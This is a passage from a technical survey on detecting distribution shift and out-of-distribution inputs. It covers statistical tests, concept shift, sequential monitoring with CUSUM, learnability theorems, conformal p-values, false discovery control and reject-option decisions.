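| KS on the classifier's probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KS on raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| MMD on an untrained network's features | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

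KS tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction detected shifts about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. The classifier trained to detect shifts needed more images than the other methods.

The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of test. The KS test on the classifier's probabilities always detected the shift in a batch of 20 images that contained only zeros, some of them also distorted. It detected slight noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. With 100 images, the detection rate was 25% when a shift affected a tenth of the images and 64% when it affected all of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only some of the images have shifted.

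Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of this comparison and got similar detection rates, with average differences of 0.03 to 0.05. They then applied the tests to a table from the online retailer Trendyol with 137.5 million rows. The KS test raised an alarm for every batch, whether or not the researchers had introduced a shift. Some columns acted as identifiers, so their values differed between the reference rows and any later batch. An analyst should remove such columns before testing.

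### A change that the inputs do not show

Suppose a shop uses a classifier to predict which orders customers will return. A supplier switches to cheaper fabric, and customers return 40% of its coats instead of 10%. If customers order the same coats as before, the input distribution is unchanged and only the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), has changed, which is called concept shift. If the classifier predicts that customers will keep the coats, its error on them rises from 10% to 40%.

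No test on the orders alone can detect this change, because anything calculated from them, including the classifier's outputs, has the same distribution before and after it. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls such a shift impossible to detect without labels. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank stocks, proves that if the distribution of inputs stays the same, no way of combining estimates of a model's error on each input can detect the shift better than chance.

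Some changes in P(Y | X) also change the distribution of the inputs. Under label shift, for example, a symptom can imply a different probability of disease during an epidemic. If 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough, a rise in pneumonia from 0.1% to 5% of patients raises the probability of pneumonia given a cough from 0.9% to 32%. It also raises the share of patients who cough from 10.1% to 14%, which a test on the inputs can detect.

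With labels, an analyst can look for concept shift directly. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes any shift over time as a statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. The input distribution shifts when the inputs X depend on time, and concept shift occurs when the labels Y depend on time even among observations with the same X.

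Pullu and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial data streams in which only the relation between inputs and labels changed. MMD and tests on combinations of columns detected the change in all 20 when the label was included as a column. KS tests on the same columns missed it in two of the five families of streams. They also changed artificial labels on the Trendyol table while keeping the inputs fixed. When the change flipped 5% to 10% of the labels, a fast approximation of MMD flagged 80% of affected batches and 3% of unaffected ones. The approximation was unreliable when fewer than 0.6% of the labels flipped.

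### Harmless and harmful shifts

With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. In a million readings, a scale error of 10 g amounts to ten standard errors. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the original training and test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, a difference they judged harmless. In another experiment, a classifier trained on photographs of objects from one side worked equally well on photographs from the other, although the tests clearly detected the shift.

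*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that a shift in the inputs can also do harm without any concept shift. If a classifier misclassifies 2% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, increasing the share of older patients from 10% to 50% raises its overall error from 3.8% to 11%.

To check whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest asking an expert to label the inputs that a trained classifier most confidently identifies as new, then measuring the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. This requires relatively few labels, but it could overstate the harm because accuracy on the most unusual inputs may be much lower than on the whole batch.

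Other methods use disagreement between classifiers instead of labels. D3M, from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, works in three steps:

1. It trains a classifier with a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer, so that it can draw many slightly different sets of predictions for the same batch.
2. On many batches of held-out ID data, it records the largest share of inputs on which any one of these sets disagrees with the classifier's main predictions.
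3. It calculates the same number for a new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

The table compares D3M with other methods on batches of 50 inputs, at a significance level of 10%. All three shifts reduce the classifier's accuracy, so a higher detection rate is better. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, and the other two shifts are changes of hospital. Detectron trains extra classifiers to disagree on the new batch while agreeing on the training data.

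| Method | Heart disease (table) | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| MMD with a learned similarity | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The ordinary tests barely detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1, though they detected at least one of the other two shifts fairly well. The disagreement-based methods did well on all three. D3M's result on heart disease varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

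D3M also rarely raised an alarm over a harmless shift in hospital records, where a classifier trained on data from before 2018 lost hardly any accuracy in later years. However, D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and like any method without labels, it cannot detect the return of the coats.

### Testing again and again

A clinic that tests fresh readings every day at a significance level of 5% has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Repeatedly testing a growing sample also raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate this with an ordinary confidence bound that should fail at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit at any single sample size chosen in advance, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of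 runs with at least one failure soon exceeded 10%.

One remedy is to divide the allowed 10% chance of a false alarm among all future tests, such as 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and so on. The tenth test would then get only about 0.01%, so it would miss most shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Their method tracks a classifier's error as labels arrive. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the current error exceeds the upper bound on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

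For example, suppose the classifier had an error of 8% on 1,000 held-out inputs, with an upper bound of 10.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the current error exceeds 15.5%. The user can set the probability of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. In a test on altered handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image was the only change that consistently caused alarms, although to a person it looks like the mildest change.

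True labels are often expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second model to label most of the inputs and a few true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the classifier's error on the inputs without true labels is 12% when measured against the second model's labels. On the inputs with true labels, its error is 10% against the second model's labels and 14% against the true ones. The corrected estimate is 12 + (14 − 10) = 16%. The correction removes the bias on average even if the second model is poor, but a better one gives earlier alarms.

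As noise in CIFAR-10 images gradually increased, the error passed the limit at step 600. The new method, which used one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, raised an alarm at about step 760, a modest improvement on step 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. These monitors allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have delayed them further.

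### Delay against false alarms

The delay is partly due to these monitors averaging the error over the whole period since monitoring began. If the error is 5% for the first 1,000 inputs and then jumps to 25%, the average reaches 10% only after another 333 inputs. To avoid this, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This will eventually produce false alarms, but they will be at least 1/δ steps apart on average, where δ is each test's probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method detects larger rises in error sooner, on average.

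CUSUM illustrates the trade-off. Olteanu and colleagues trace this method for detecting change points to Page in 1954. For the faulty scale, each reading of x kg adds 0.2(x − 4.5) − 0.02 to a running sum, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. The added amount is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is with the fault than without it. It averages −0.02 before the fault and +0.02 afterwards. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold.

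| Threshold | Average readings until a false alarm | Average delay after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1,100 | about 110 readings |
| 5 | about 9,100 | about 210 readings |
| 7 | about 69,000 | about 310 readings |

Raising the threshold by 2 adds about 100 readings to the delay but makes false alarms roughly eight times rarer. At a threshold of 5, a clinic that weighs 20 cats a day would detect a shift after about ten days and have a false alarm about every 15 months.

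Detecting gradual changes also requires a suitable reference sample. If the scale drifts by 20 g a month and the clinic takes 1,000 readings each month, two consecutive months differ by only 0.45 standard errors, so comparing each month with the previous one will miss the drift. Comparing with a fixed reference month shows a difference of 5.4 standard errors after a year. But if the cats gain weight every winter, a fixed reference from July will cause an alarm every January, so the clinic should compare each January with earlier Januaries instead.

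## When is detection possible without examples of out-of-distribution inputs?

The tests in the previous section compare old inputs with a batch of new ones, so they use examples of the shifted data. A detector for single inputs usually has to learn from ID examples alone, before any OOD input has arrived. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible.

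In their setting, a training algorithm receives n ID examples and produces a detector. The detector then faces a mixture of inputs, of which a share α is OOD. Leaving aside confusion between the known classes, its risk is its overall error rate:

risk = (1 − α) × (share of ID inputs rejected) + α × (share of OOD inputs accepted)

For example, if 10% of inputs are OOD and the detector rejects 5% of ID inputs and accepts 30% of OOD inputs, the risk is 0.045 + 0.03 = 0.075. The algorithm has no access to α or the OOD distribution. Detection is learnable for a collection of possible ID–OOD pairs if one algorithm gets close to the lowest achievable risk for every pair in the collection, given enough ID examples.

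### Overlapping distributions

Suppose ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and OOD values evenly between 1 and 3. A detector should accept values below 1 and reject values above 2, but whether it should accept values between 1 and 2 depends on α, the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting the overlap gives a risk of 0.05 and rejecting it gives 0.45. If 90% are OOD, the two risks swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

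Fang and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Detection is not learnable if the collection includes an overlapping pair with every possible α and the available detectors include some that accept nearly all ID inputs and some that reject nearly all OOD inputs.

AUROC does not depend on α, but the best ranking still depends on the unknown OOD distribution. In Li and colleagues' example, the ID data form a bell curve around 0 and the OOD data form one around 2, so the best ranking treats larger values as more likely to be OOD. If the OOD data lay around −2 instead, the AUROC of that ranking would fall from 0.92 to 0.08.

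Even when detection is not learnable, a detector may still do reasonably well in every case. For example, flagging values far from 0 in either direction works fairly well in both cases. The theorem only rules out matching the best detector for each case.

### Disjoint supports are not enough

If the ID and OOD distributions have disjoint supports, no input can come from both, so a perfect detector exists. Fang and colleagues prove that an algorithm that chooses from a family of detectors with limited flexibility still cannot always find a perfect one. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval accepts the outer two of three points and rejects the middle one.

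Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, detection is learnable for all disjoint pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10^362,500 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. In the worst case, the algorithm would need to be trained on a large share of the images that its ID distribution can produce.

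Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask whether the algorithm would succeed if it could choose any detector and collect as many examples as it needed. They distinguish two standards:

- **Uniform learnability:** once the user has chosen an acceptable risk and an acceptable chance of failure, one sample size is enough for every pair in the collection.
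- **Non-uniform learnability:** the algorithm may take more examples for some ID distributions than for others, with no common limit, but it must eventually stop and return a good detector.

Disjoint supports do not guarantee learnability, even in the non-uniform sense. Suppose ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that there may be a hole one millionth wide somewhere in the interval. If there is a hole, every OOD input falls on a single point inside it. Even if there is no hole, 1,000 training examples would all miss the stretch where it might have been 99.9% of the time, so the training data almost never show whether there is a hole.

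If 10% of inputs are OOD, an algorithm can keep its risk below 0.09 only if it accepts a point in the possible hole less than 90% of the time, wherever that hole could be. If there is no hole, the algorithm then rejects more than 10% of ID inputs, which alone adds more than 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to its risk. In general, if a fraction α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an average risk below α(1 − α) for all disjoint pairs. In this example the bound is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 risk of accepting everything.

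Ten million examples would probably reveal a hole of this width, but there could always be a narrower one, so the algorithm can never determine whether it has seen enough data. This case also refutes a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family of detectors is simple enough for ordinary classification and contains a good detector for each pair. A family of detectors that each accept everything between 0 and 1 except one point has a VC dimension of only 1.

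These are worst-case results. Garov and Chaudhuri note that when researchers test detectors, no adversary picks the distributions to make the algorithm fail, and they suggest studying average cases instead. Their other results identify assumptions that exclude such holes:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| A gap larger than a known distance | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum size |
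| Disjoint supports, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex ID support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex ID support with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum size |

### Why a known gap makes detection possible

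Suppose every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from the ID support. The training examples all lie in the support, so no OOD input is within τ of any of them. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ accepts an input only if it is within τ of a training example, so it will never accept an OOD input.

For example, suppose healthy adult cats at a clinic weigh between 2 and 6 kg, and OOD animals always fall more than 0.5 kg outside that range. The detector accepts any weight within 0.5 kg of a training example, so with training weights of 2.3, 3.1, 4.0 and 5.2 kg, it accepts 1.8 to 4.5 kg and 4.7 to 5.7 kg. It rejects every OOD animal, because these all weigh less than 1.5 kg or more than 6.5 kg. It also wrongly rejects a 4.6 kg cat, but one more training example near that weight would fix this. False alarms are the detector's only errors, and they become rarer as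 the training examples cover more of the support.

A detector that has only a description of ID data can therefore reject foxes and airplanes without any examples of them, because the assumed gap guarantees that they are outside the accepted region. But the ID data cannot confirm that the gap exists. Held-out ID examples show how often the detector raises false alarms, but not whether a future OOD input will come closer than τ.

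Garov and Chaudhuri also calculate how many examples are enough:

1. Divide the region that may contain ID data into M cells, each with a diameter of at most τ. One training example in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell.
2. Ignore every cell that contains less than ε/M of the ID probability. Together, these cells contain less than ε, so missing all of them causes a false-alarm rate below ε.
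3. The chance that N examples all miss a particular remaining cell is at most (1 − ε/M)^N, which is at most exp(−εN/M). The chance that they miss at least one remaining cell is therefore at most M exp(−εN/M).
4. This chance is at most δ if N is at least (M/ε) ln(M/δ).

The calculation requires a known maximum size for the ID support, because otherwise M has no limit. Without a known maximum, the algorithm can first use some examples to find a region that contains nearly all the ID probability, then fill that region. It needs more examples when the data are more spread out, so detection is only non-uniformly learnable.

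### No free lunch

Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem shows why no single sample size can work without such a limit. The theorem applies to any collection of pairs that can divide arbitrarily many points into ID and OOD in every possible way, and that allows any distribution of probability within each support. The gap case meets these conditions because points spaced 2τ apart can each be ID or OOD, and an unbounded space can hold any number of them.

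Suppose an algorithm uses N examples, and 3N points are randomly split into 2N ID points and N OOD points, with the points in each group equally likely. The examples include at most N of the ID points, so at least N ID points remain that the algorithm can't distinguish from the N OOD points. If it accepts all the unseen points, it accepts every OOD input, and its risk is α. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least half of the ID inputs, and its risk is at least (1 − α)/2.

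No algorithm can guarantee an average risk below the smaller of these two numbers. If 10% of inputs are OOD, the limit is 0.10, which is also the risk of accepting every input. A larger N does not help, because the construction can always use more points.

### The price in high dimensions

Even when the gap is known and the region is limited, the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. The table shows this growth for a cube with sides of length 1 when τ is 0.1. The last column gives the number of examples that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with probability at least 95%.

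| Dimensions | Cells of diameter 0.1 or less | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,060 |
| 2 | 225 | 38,000 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 1.4 million |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 2.4 billion |
| 10 | about 10^15 | about 10^18 |

The calculation is cautious, so fewer examples may suffice, but a tighter proof cannot bring the number down to a practical level if the ID data are spread evenly over the cube. A ball of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions fills only about 2.6 × 10^−10 of the cube, so in that case this detector needs at least 12 billion examples to reduce its average false-alarm rate to 5%.

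The algorithm needs a similar number of examples when τ is unknown and it must shrink the balls as it collects more data. In 1980, Devroye and Wise proposed estimating a support by a union of balls. According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), the estimate converges to the true support if the radius shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) cites an error of order (ln n / n)^(1/d) for supports with a sufficiently regular boundary. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the error in ten dimensions takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many examples.

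Real data rarely fill the whole space. If the ID data lie on a straight line through the ten-dimensional cube, the line is at most 3.2 long, and 32 cells of diameter 0.1 can cover it. The number of cells needed then depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a typical point.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet photographs have an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43, although each consists of 150,528 numbers. Estimates vary with the method. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports values from 21 to 59 for two ImageNet classes, and about 70 for one of them after adjusting the contrast. Even 26 dimensions are too many to fill with examples, because dividing each into ten intervals gives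 10^26 cells, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images.

### Smooth densities

There may be no fixed gap between the ID data and some near-OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a limit on how quickly a density can change is also enough, provided the supports are disjoint. They require |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ, where f is either the ID or the OOD density. With γ = 1, C is the steepest slope allowed.

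If the OOD density is smooth, it is zero throughout the ID support and can rise only gradually outside it. With data on a line, γ = 1 and C = 2, the density is at most 0.2 at a distance of 0.1 from the ID support. The interval of width 0.1 beside the support contains at most 1% of OOD inputs, so the detector can accept small neighbourhoods of the training examples with little risk of accepting OOD inputs.

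If the ID density is smooth, it must fall gradually to zero before the OOD region begins. The algorithm can therefore apply a density threshold by dividing the space into small cells and accepting only those with enough training examples. The narrow hole from the earlier example is impossible here because, with γ = 1 and C = 10, a density of 1 can fall to zero and rise back to 1 only over a stretch at least 0.2 wide.

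The result does not apply to the example of cats, dogs and foxes on the scale. Their bell curves are smooth but extend over the whole line, so the support of any OOD distribution must overlap theirs.

Fang and colleagues reach another positive result by assuming that ID and OOD inputs together fill a known region of finite size, with a combined density that is nowhere too high or too low. Detection is then learnable if a family of detectors with limited flexibility includes a perfect one for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. OOD inputs cannot all fall in a small gap in the ID data, because they must cover every part of the region that the ID data leave empty. Many classical outlier detectors for tabular data similarly assume that outliers are uniformly spread.

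### Convex supports

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the ID support is convex, a detector can safely accept the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. On a line, the hull is the interval from the lowest to the highest example, and accepting it makes detection uniformly learnable.

Detection is harder in two dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri describe an ID distribution on a disc, with 99% of its probability on the circle at the edge and 1% inside. The convex hull of a finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it contains at most about 1% of the ID probability, however many examples the algorithm collects.

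Requiring the ID distribution to have a density solves this problem, because the edge has no area and therefore no probability. But most of the probability could still lie in an extremely thin ring just inside the edge, and a thinner ring takes more examples to cover. This is why detection is non-uniformly but not uniformly learnable. Convexity is also a strong assumption for real data. If cats and dogs form two separate clusters, their convex hull includes the space between them, where a fox might be.

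### How features can create a gap

The size of a gap matters only relative to the spread of the ID data. If no two ID inputs are more than τ apart, a single training example is enough, whatever the number of dimensions. Classifier training can bring the data closer to this case because it often pulls the features of each class together. If all cats are within τ of one another in feature space, and all dogs are too, one example of each class is enough, as long as foxes are more than τ from both classes.

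*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) formalizes part of this argument. If ID anomaly scores have a standard deviation of σ and the average OOD score is at least Δ above the ID average, a detector with its threshold Δ/2 above the ID average rejects at most 4σ²/Δ² of ID inputs. When Δ = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 4% to 0.04%.

The paper concludes that the detection risk vanishes as σ shrinks, but the formula covers only false alarms. If half of the OOD inputs score the same as the ID average and the other half score 2Δ higher, the average gap is still Δ, yet the detector misses the first half. For the risk to vanish, every OOD input must score far from the ID average.

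*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou et al., 2025) analyses features that compress the ID data into fewer dimensions. Suppose the third of three features is always zero for ID inputs. A test can then reject an input with features (2, 1, 0.5), which must be OOD provided the features change continuously with the input. But an OOD input with features (2, 1, 0) passes the test, and if ID inputs vary in all three features, the test detects nothing. Every input it rejects is OOD, while those it accepts may be either, which is the reverse of the guarantee for a known gap.

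Their experiments suggest that pretraining makes distances between a network's features more useful for detection. On CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours had an average AUROC of 0.922 with a network pretrained on a large general collection, and 0.839 with one trained only on CIFAR-100. The energy score hardly changed, at 0.855 with pretraining and 0.843 without. The networks had similar accuracy but different depths, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

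### How features can erase a gap

Compressing inputs into features can also remove the gap between ID and OOD inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which a network maps OOD inputs into regions occupied by ID features. If a fox and a dog have identical features, every score calculated from those features is the same for both, even if the photographs are far apart. The overlap between cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' three-class experiment is a less extreme case.

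Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that detection is certain to fail with some training tasks. Suppose each input consists of two independent parts, and the training task depends only on the first. A representation that keeps only what the task needs then contains no information about the second part. If the ID and OOD classes differ only in that part, their features have the same distribution, and no detector based on those features can do better than chance.

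One example is a network trained on unlabeled photographs of faces. Photographs with unfamiliar expressions are OOD, but the network responds only weakly to the eyebrows and mouth, so it misses what distinguishes them. The theorem assumes perfect compression and strict independence, and a real network may keep some of the missing information. Training with labels does not fully solve the problem either, as the overlap between cats and dogs shows.

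One remedy is to limit how much the network can distort distances. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes the condition

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

where h(x) is the feature vector of x, d measures the distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse, because a gap of τ between inputs becomes a gap of at least L₁τ between features.

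The same limit restricts useful compression. The spread of the ID data can shrink to no less than L₁ times its original size, and the gap can grow to no more than L₂ times its original size. The ratio of gap to spread can therefore grow by at most a factor of L₂/L₁, which is four when L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2. The choice of d also matters. If d compares images pixel by pixel, the network must preserve differences in lighting as well as differences between a dog and a fox.

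## How is a score turned into a decision, and what can be guaranteed?

ID data are enough to control a detector's false-alarm rate, without any assumption about OOD inputs. The usual method is to compute anomaly scores for held-out ID inputs, then set the threshold to reject a chosen fraction of them, such as the highest-scoring 5%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, that threshold lies between the 50th- and 51st-highest scores.

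A threshold set from training-data scores would be misleading because detectors tend to score their own training data as more normal than new data from the same distribution. In the extreme case, a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 gives every training row a score of 0, since each row is its own nearest neighbour. A threshold based on those scores would reject almost every new input.

### Conformal p-values

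A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new score is compared with n held-out ID scores, called calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration scores, and 4 of them are at least as high as the score of a new photograph. The p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. The formula follows from a short argument:

1. Suppose the photograph is ID and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition.
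2. If there are no ties, the photograph's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 1,000th.
3. Its actual rank is 5th, and an ID input ranks 5th or higher with probability 5/1,000.

A detector that flags every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 therefore raises a false alarm on at most 5% of ID inputs, on average. This holds for any score and any distribution, provided the calibration data and new ID data are exchangeable.

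The p-value does not guarantee any particular detection rate. If the anomaly score were a random number, the detector would still flag only 5% of ID inputs, but also only 5% of OOD inputs.

The false-alarm guarantee also holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how much the actual rate varies between sets. With a target of 5% and 99 calibration scores, the actual rate is between 1.7% and 10% for 95% of calibration sets. With 999 scores, the range narrows to 3.7% to 6.4%.

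Bates and colleagues also show how to increase the p-values so that the guarantee holds for, say, 90% of calibration sets instead of only on average. With 1,000 calibration scores, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, which makes real outliers harder to flag.

### When most alarms are false

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

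A stricter threshold helps, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs. The table shows this trade-off when ID and OOD scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

| False-alarm rate | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 10 | 77% |

Only very strict thresholds are useful here. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so this detector's AUROC of 0.99, though excellent by the standards of most benchmarks, doesn't show how well it works at the strict ones.

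### Limiting the share of false alarms

A user can limit the false discovery rate instead of choosing a false-alarm rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. The 1995 Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits it for a batch of m inputs. The procedure sorts their p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the chosen limit. It then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

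For example, suppose α is 10% and the four lowest p-values among ten inputs are 0.001, 0.008, 0.025 and 0.045, while the rest are above 0.2. The first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the first three inputs. A fixed threshold of 0.05 would have flagged four.

Conformal p-values are not independent, because they share the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, but some other methods, such as Fisher's test, do not. Fisher's test combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

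The procedure can also fail to find anything. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 test inputs, 1,000 calibration scores and a 10% limit. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none. A perfect detector finds all the anomalies if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five.

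By the same calculation, flagging 100 OOD inputs among 100,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration scores if there are no false alarms. The detector must also separate the OOD inputs from nearly all ID inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they find this way.

The false discovery rate is also only an average. A procedure can meet a 10% limit even if half of its alarms are false in one batch out of five, as long as none are false in the other four. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) therefore studies bounds on the actual share of false alarms.

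### What to do after an alarm

A system has three main options when its detector raises an alarm:

- **Abstain.** A food app can reply that it does not recognise a dish.
- **Ask a person.** A hospital can send an unusual scan to a radiologist.
- **Fall back on a safe default.** A self-driving car can slow down, if that is safe in traffic.

Human review works only if there are enough reviewers. In the base-rate example, they would have to examine 5,090 inputs to find the 95 that are OOD.

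In reject-option theory, a system accepts or rejects an answer depending on which has the lower expected loss. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. If the classifier's most likely class has probability p, accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should reject when p is below 1 − c. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) calls this Chow's decision rule. For example, if a wrong answer costs €10 and a review costs €1, then c is 0.1 and the system should reject any answer with a probability below 90%.

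This rule relies on the classifier's probabilities being accurate, which they often aren't for OOD inputs. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) extends the theory to a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. Let q be the probability that an input is OOD, and L the cost of accepting an OOD input. The expected cost of accepting is then

(1 − q)(1 − p) + qL

The system should reject an input when this expression exceeds c. The first term is the risk of misclassifying an ID input, and the second is the risk of accepting an OOD input. A detector that considers only one of these risks can make serious mistakes.

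The probability q depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose an input is 20 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one. If 0.1% of all inputs are OOD, q is 2%, but if 1% are OOD, q is 17%. With p = 95% and L = 1, accepting the input has an expected loss of 0.07 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. If c is 0.1, the system should accept the input in the first case and reject it in the second. If accepting an OOD input is five times as bad as an ordinary mistake (L = 5), it should reject the input in both cases.

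### Valid but rare inputs

A detector can meet its guaranteed overall false-alarm rate and still reject some groups far more often than others. Suppose 2% of the cats at a veterinary clinic belong to large breeds such as the Maine Coon, and a detector rejects 60% of them but only 3.9% of other cats. The overall false-alarm rate is about 5%, as guaranteed, but large cats are about 15 times as likely to be rejected. If rejected cats have to wait for a specialist, large breeds will be delayed disproportionately often. In a hospital, the same could happen to patients with rare conditions.

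One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, as with the context-specific thresholds above. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops conformal p-values for inputs that are unusual only in their context. But separate calibration leaves few scores for rare groups, and it requires the analyst to know the groups in advance. For example, a threshold calibrated on all cats guarantees nothing about a rare breed.

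### When class proportions change

Even common classes can have different false-alarm rates. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) found that this happens in image classifiers because the typical maximum logit differs between classes. The overall rate therefore changes with the mix of classes. If a detector rejects 2% of cats and 8% of dogs, its false-alarm rate is 5% when the two are equally common, but 7.4% when 90% of the animals are dogs.

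Guarrera and colleagues simulated many random changes in class proportions for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Larger changes could move the false-alarm rate further from 5%, with deviations of about one percentage point. An increase of that size would add about 1,000 false alarms for 99,900 in-distribution inputs.

They set a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that it accepts 95% of held-out inputs with that prediction. The false-alarm rate then stays nearly constant when class proportions change. The guarantee is only approximate because the threshold depends on the predicted class, which is sometimes wrong.

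### When ID data drift

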